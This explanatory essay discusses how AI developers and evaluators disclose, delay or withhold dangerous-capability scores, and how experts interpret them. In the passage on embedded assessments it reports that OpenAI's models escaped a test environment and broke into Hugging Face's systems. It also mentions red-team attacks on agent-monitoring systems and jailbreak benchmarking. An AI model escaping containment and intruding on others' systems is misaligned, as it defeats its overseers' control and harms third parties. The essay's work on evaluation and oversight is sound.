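| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
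| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

An expert who saw only the first column would think o1 and GPT-4o are equally dangerous, and one who saw only the second might think o1 is as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be much more useful to someone who stole it.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute for testing those versions. They classified the models using thresholds they call arbitrary, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. A knowledge threshold of 50% would have changed how Claude 3.5 Sonnet was classified.

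Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability either. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without them. The training that stops a model from refusing may also damage its skills. A developer that reported only the score obtained without safeguards could understate what the model can do, which is another reason to publish both scores.

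Bowen and colleagues compared companies' disclosures and found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with safeguards and for versions that rarely refused. Anthropic had reported results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give both kinds of result to approved government bodies. They think the public should learn at least whether a model crossed a threshold the company had set in advance, and preferably the scores themselves.

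### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to supply the missing details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Cards*) instead built a platform that collects published results automatically and shows readers what is missing, without giving grades. It shows whether readers have the settings needed to repeat a test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether different reports are comparable.

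The platform shows specialists the technical details, such as which settings are missing, and gives other readers a plain sentence, for example that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark and marking rule, because two results with the same benchmark name may come from different questions.

Reuel and colleagues applied the platform to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and no benchmark had a link to a plan registered before testing. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

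Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 sets of results from several organisations, 52% contained differences larger than the platform's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a test of 100 questions a 5-point difference could easily be noise. Unless organisations report their settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference came from chance or from how each one ran the test.

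Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, so the percentages can't be applied directly to the biology and hacking tests in model reports. Some developers may also have published details in places the platform doesn't search. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed liked the cards, and one said they saved a lot of time. Systematic tests of how people use the cards haven't been done yet, so it isn't known whether they improve anyone's judgement.

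### Do readers use intervals and caveats?

Uncertainty intervals are useful only if readers take account of them. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) describes an experiment in which policymakers, aid officials and researchers estimated the effects of development programmes. They then saw study results whose estimates and confidence intervals the experimenters had varied at random, and gave new estimates. They paid too little attention to the width of the intervals.

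For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first interval justified a weight of about 0.45, and its narrower one about 0.7. An expert who behaved like these participants might give both scores a weight closer to 0.55, which is too much for the first and too little for the second. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found a similar pattern in two kinds of experiment, as well as in sports betting and financial markets.

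Participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiment also became too confident. The ranges they considered 95% likely to contain the true effect were 31% narrower than their earlier beliefs and the new evidence justified. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a correctly centred range that narrow would contain the true effect only about 82% of the time. The researchers were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, so professional experience with studies may do little to reduce bias.

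People accounted for precision better when the experimenters showed them a study's sample size than when they showed the equivalent uncertainty interval. They also responded more to new information when the experimenters added the range of the middle half of the distribution. A developer could easily apply the first finding by printing "100 questions, ten runs" beside its interval. But a large number of questions can give false reassurance if the questions are badly chosen.

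Other research suggests that readers pay more attention to a study's size than to some other signs of its quality. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian mayors valued larger studies more but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Nakajima (2021) found that American education policymakers preferred large studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. If readers of model reports are similar, they may notice how many questions a benchmark has but overlook how little it resembles a real attack.

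Verbal caveats may have even less effect. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) recruited 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. They randomly assigned each one to read a summary of medical evidence with or without a short section on its limitations, typically 27 words about problems such as small samples or a high risk of bias. Average confidence in the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely. Readers who saw the limitations rated the review as slightly more rigorous, though this could easily be chance.

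These clinicians may have ignored the caveats or already assumed that the evidence had such flaws. Their confidence was below the middle of the scale even without the extra section. Specialists who read many model reports might likewise learn little from a sentence saying that benchmarks have limitations, but they might learn more if told that o1 and o3 had taken the easier version of a test.

Even if a caveat lowered confidence, it wouldn't necessarily make readers more accurate. If a general warning makes experts give every score 20% less weight, they will trust poor tests less but also underuse good ones. A useful caveat has to make experts discount scores from poor tests more than scores from good ones. The clinicians' trial measured confidence, not accuracy, so it couldn't have shown whether a caveat did this.

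Readers may need help with the calculation as well as the facts. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences designed a test of two aids, a side-by-side comparison and an impact calculator, for policymakers judging the value of programmes. Vivalt and Coville report that earlier studies had some success in using decision aids and training in statistics to improve how people use evidence. An expert could enter their own estimate and range into a calculator for capability scores, which would then apply the precision rule to the published score and its interval. The expert would still have to decide how much to widen that interval to account for the errors it leaves out.

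## When to delay, restrict or withhold a score

A publisher considering withholding a score must decide separately what to release, who receives it, and when. AISI published how often OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy but keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, which restricts the content. A developer that sends full results to a government and a summary to everyone else restricts the audience. A security firm that describes a software flaw only after the maker has fixed it restricts the timing.

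A good reason for one of these restrictions may not support another. A test question that would help somebody grow a pathogen should stay secret for years, but the danger doesn't justify hiding how many such questions a model answered, or keeping the questions from a vetted reviewer.

### Reasons for holding back

Some of the material behind a score could help attackers. Shevlane and colleagues warn that others could train a model on the questions in a dangerous-capability test, and that the prompts testers use to draw out a skill may also work on similar models. They think even the result alone can be hazardous, because it might encourage a government to invest in a new weapon. They cite a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

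That argument is strongest for a model nobody outside the company can use. Once a model is on sale, attackers can test what it can do. A ranking could still save them that work, which matters more for open-weight models because developers can't repair or recall downloaded copies. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested attacks on the safeguards of eight open-weight models. It withheld each model's results for particular types of harm until it could give margins of error, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

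Disclosing a high score before release may also lead competitors to cut their own safety work to catch up. Dangerous skills tend to rise with a model's general ability, so competitors may take the score as a sign that they are falling behind. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could tell each other only that a model has crossed a high threshold and wait until release to say more. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears at release, when rivals can test the model themselves, but it may last much longer for a model that a company uses only internally.

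If a developer reports only whether a score crossed a threshold, rivals learn little, but so do outside experts. Suppose readers think every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Learning that a model scored below a threshold of 80 reduces the standard deviation of their estimate only from 29 points to 23, whereas learning which 20-point band the score is in reduces it to about 6. Under threshold reporting, the model could also improve from 20 to 75 without the report changing.

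Publishing the questions can ruin a test. They may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train on them deliberately. Training on the questions makes a model look safer than it is if the test measures safeguards, and more dangerous than it is if the test measures capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private. A publisher can still release the score and a harmless sample question, and can release the old questions once it has replaced them.

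A delay can also protect experts' independent estimates, if they record them before the score comes out. It is less likely to keep them doing as much of their own testing. In the earlier model of costly evidence, 20 experts who don't know a score is coming gather 10 units of precision each, and the score then brings the pool to 204. If they see the score first, they gather less, and the pool is only 124. But experts who know that a score is due next month have the same reason to cut back as experts who already have it, so the pool would also be 124. If a publisher delayed every score, experts would soon learn to wait for the scores.

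### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct errors in numbers they haven't seen. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's apparent 125% threshold only because Anthropic had published the numbers behind it.

A developer can reduce this drawback by showing the full evidence to a government institute. But its verdict then becomes another result that all other experts rely on, and nobody else can catch the institute's mistakes. Two or three reviewers with different methods would be safer than one.

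Delay also harms people who could have used the time to prepare. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to strengthen their defences. If AISI had waited three months, those organisations would have started preparing three months later, while attackers with access to the models could have discovered the capability anyway.

Companies don't reliably disclose more over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their data, models and users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may be because the researchers changed many indicators and added new companies. They found that companies usually disclose some evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about the methods, and that only some let outsiders test a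 model before release. Experts therefore often receive a score without the details they need to decide how much weight to give it.

### Why silence is a signal

Readers can learn from a missing score if they know the publisher chose to withhold it. Suppose a test scores models from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very dangerous), with every score equally likely. Each developer knows its own score, can prove it and wants to look safe. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 50, every developer with a score below 50 would publish. Readers would then infer that the silent developers had scores between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so those with scores below 75 would publish too. This would repeat until only the developer of the most dangerous model had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

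Unravelling stops early if some developers have no result to publish. Suppose 75 out of 100 developers ran the test, and readers can't tell which ones. The 50 developers with scores below about 67 publish. The 25 with higher scores stay silent, as do the 25 that never ran the test. Readers should estimate about 67 for every silent developer, which is the average of 50 for the untested models and 83 for the hidden results. A model that scored 95 then looks 28 points safer than it is, and an untested model looks 17 points more dangerous than it probably is.

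These readers are also fairly sophisticated. Someone who infers nothing from silence would estimate 50 for the silent developers, which is 17 points too low.

A developer's silence about dangerous capabilities is especially hard to interpret. A responsible developer may withhold a result because publishing it would be hazardous, and hazardous results are more likely to be high ones, so outsiders can mistake caution for evasion, or the reverse. Some developers may also want a high hacking score because it advertises the model's skill, and so may withhold a low one. A reader who doesn't know what the developer wanted can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the model's capability.

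Public pressure may discourage developers from withholding information, but only up to a point. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a developer may publish just enough to avoid standing out.

A publisher can make its silence easier to interpret by announcing a test, and the rule for publishing the result, before it knows the score. In the example, if the 75 developers had announced their tests, readers would know which silent developers were withholding a score and would no longer suspect the 25 that ran no test. The rule could allow the publisher to withhold a hazardous result if an independent body confirms the hazard and says so publicly.

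Publishers also need a rule for noisy results. A publisher that waits for a better measurement has to decide which results are too noisy to release, and readers can't check whether it is stricter with unwelcome ones. METR instead published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and said that it considered none of them robust. Careless readers may anchor on one of the numbers, but everyone can see what METR found.

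### Four levels of public disclosure

Outside reviewers with access to a developer's secrets face the same choices about publication. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

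*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how such reviews could work. It focuses on monitoring, security controls and whether models behave as intended, rather than on dangerous capabilities, but its four levels of disclosure would suit a capability test equally well.

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public accountability |
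| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that the developer did well |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| Detailed report | All of the above, plus methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | More work, and more risk of revealing something sensitive |

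Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, stating which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it rejects the others.

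A narrow right of redaction must not let a developer withhold a result because it is embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that would let a developer redact information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party. The developer could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" is a broad category, since almost any bad result could drive away a company's customers, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides what the category covers.

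Reviews so far have fallen short of this. The agreement for the OpenAI investigation let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* didn't need the companies' approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking every omission, so readers can't judge whether the unmarked omissions matter.

An agreement might also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but not the announcement that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause could persuade more developers to take part, but would also let them suppress bad news. By the logic of unravelling, sceptical readers would treat a blocked report as a bad sign, particularly if most other reviews led to published reports. Less sceptical readers might be reassured just because independent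 experts had carried out a review.

Readers will notice if a quarterly report doesn't appear. If a developer instead commissions reviews only when it chooses, it may do so when it expects a good result, and nobody can tell when one is missing. But at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by about 60% in the three months between reports, so Charnock and colleagues also want targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

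Evaluators can also report to audiences other than the public. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board and, in exceptional cases, send a largely unredacted report to a government body, which could then act on details that would be dangerous to publish. They expect this to be hard to arrange while the reviews are voluntary, because developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them.

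### What developers have promised

Developers' written policies did little to protect outside reviewers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

Their other promises about publishing and sharing evaluation results varied widely. Anthropic scored highest, at 77%, for committing to publish summaries and to share results with government bodies, among others. OpenAI scored 64%. It promised to publish information relevant to its decisions about major releases, but did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached its "Critical" level. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It aimed to tell governments if a model passed one of its thresholds and posed a serious risk to public safety, but did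 not commit to publishing its results.

These grades describe written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Anthropic, for example, never used its right to veto METR's reviews. Some of the frameworks have changed since, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly committed to embedded assessments. But a promise made in advance is more useful to readers than good behaviour the company could stop at any time, because a lack of bad news from reviewers is real evidence if the developer has given up the right to suppress their reports.

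### What the law requires

Laws on AI transparency set a minimum for disclosure but mostly require summaries. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary, because developers may show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

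Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. A model report's summary must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Developers may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure on publication doesn't require them to mark what they removed. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's rules for comparing models.

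The EU's AI Office can see much more than the public, because developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and provide it on request. The code therefore limits who can see the details but doesn't let developers withhold them from everyone. Other experts will find a missing report hard to interpret, since the model may be exempt or the developer may have decided that publication wasn't necessary.

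California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By the time they release a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

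Developers in California may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These descriptions make the California rules more useful to outside experts than the EU code. An expert who reads that a developer removed a laboratory protocol for public safety learns what kind of evidence exists and where to be cautious.

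SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer that ran ten tests and summarised only the reassuring one might break this rule, though a court would have to decide. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside experts may therefore know less about a developer's most advanced systems than about its other models.

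Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Charnock and colleagues. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on frameworks. An auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even if the framework's tests were poor. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

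Neither the EU code nor SB 53 explicitly requires a developer to publish the score itself. It might be enough to state in a summary that the model stayed below the developer's threshold, and experts would then have to rely on the developer's choice of threshold.

### The estimate-first procedure

An estimate-first procedure lets experts use a score without losing the judgement they would have made otherwise. A careful version has seven steps:

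1. The organiser writes a question with a definite answer. It says who the attackers are, which safeguards are on and by what date the harm must occur.
2. Each expert receives the same background material, but not the score, other people's estimates or a suggested starting figure.
3. Each expert privately records an estimate, a range and brief reasons, and the organiser stores them.
4. Each expert predicts the score and says how a much higher or lower one would change their estimate.
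5. The organiser reveals the score, with its interval, the test conditions and any known faults.
6. Each expert keeps or revises the estimate and says why.
7. The experts see one another's answers and, if there is time, revise again.

The procedure avoids several problems in the SaferAI and FRI studies, including vague questions and a supplied starting figure. It also separates the response to the score (step 6) from the response to other people (step 7), which FRI's second survey mixed together.

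The organiser should keep both the first and the revised estimates. An official who wants one specialist's best judgement should use that specialist's revised estimate. To get the panel's best judgement, the official should average the first estimates and then adjust the average once to account for the score, as in the earlier example with 25 experts.

Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise, the suspect's print might influence which features the examiner notices in a smudged crime-scene print. The examiner still needs the suspect's print to reach a conclusion, and an expert should likewise still use a good score, but only after recording their own assessment.

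The most relevant measured benefit comes from Rader and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, in which people who guessed before seeing advice were more accurate overall. Neither SaferAI nor FRI has compared asking experts to estimate AI risk before they see a score with showing them the score first, so the size of any benefit for AI risk estimates is unknown.

The procedure also has a drawback when the score is accurate, because experts who have committed to a number may move too little towards the score. Step 4 may help, because experts decide how much the score should matter before they see it and have a reason to defend their estimates. The first estimates aren't fully independent either. Most specialists have read about earlier models' scores, and errors in those scores may already affect what they expect from the next one.

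### How much time it takes

Recording an estimate takes much less time than gathering evidence for one. SaferAI's experts had only minutes for each task, but a specialist who wants to run tests first may need weeks.

A publisher can avoid most of the delay by asking experts while the test is still running. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which was plenty of time to ask a panel whether the next models would solve it and what success would mean. With those answers on file, AISI could have published the result as soon as it arrived. Protecting independent estimates is therefore a good reason to contact experts earlier, but rarely a good reason to hold back a finished score.

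This works only for planned tests. If a tester unexpectedly finds that a model can break into hospital networks, no panel will be ready. If criminals could use the same method to shut down one more hospital every day, a week's delay would let them shut down seven, and no improvement in the panel's average is worth that. The tester should immediately warn the people who can fix the problem. An organiser can still ask a few experts for a quick estimate before those experts read the report, as long as nobody waits for the answers.

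Urgent findings often include hazardous details, because a method that works today is both the most important to fix and the most useful to attackers. Security researchers handle this by telling the software maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details later, often after about 90 days. This works less well for biology because nobody can patch a virus, so some details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

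### Matching the release to the situation

The best form of release depends on how strong the score is compared with the experts' own evidence, how urgent the danger is, and whether the details would help an attacker. In the table, a score is strong if it is much more precise than one expert's own estimate, and weak if it is no more precise. The recommendations are based on the arguments above, not on experiments comparing these forms of release.

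| Score | Experts' own evidence | Urgent? | Hazardous detail? | Suggested release (reasoning, not a finding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | No | No | Publish the score and methods as soon as they are ready |
| Strong | Substantial | No | No | Record experts' estimates during testing, then publish the score and methods |
| Weak | Substantial | No | No | Record experts' estimates during testing, then publish all runs and say that the score deserves little weight |
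| Weak | Little | No | No | Announce the test, try to improve it, and publish by a fixed date whatever the result |
| Strong | Either | No | Yes | Publish the score and interval, and give the questions and methods to vetted reviewers who can publish their conclusions |
| Weak | Either | No | Yes | Publish the interval and the reasons for doubt, and ask vetted reviewers to help improve the test |
| Strong | Either | Yes | No | Publish at once, and collect first estimates only if this causes no delay |
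| Weak | Either | Yes | No | Publish at once as a provisional result, with a date for the next test |
| Either | Either | Yes | Yes | Tell the government and anyone who can fix the problem at once, publish a warning without the details, and release more when it is safe |
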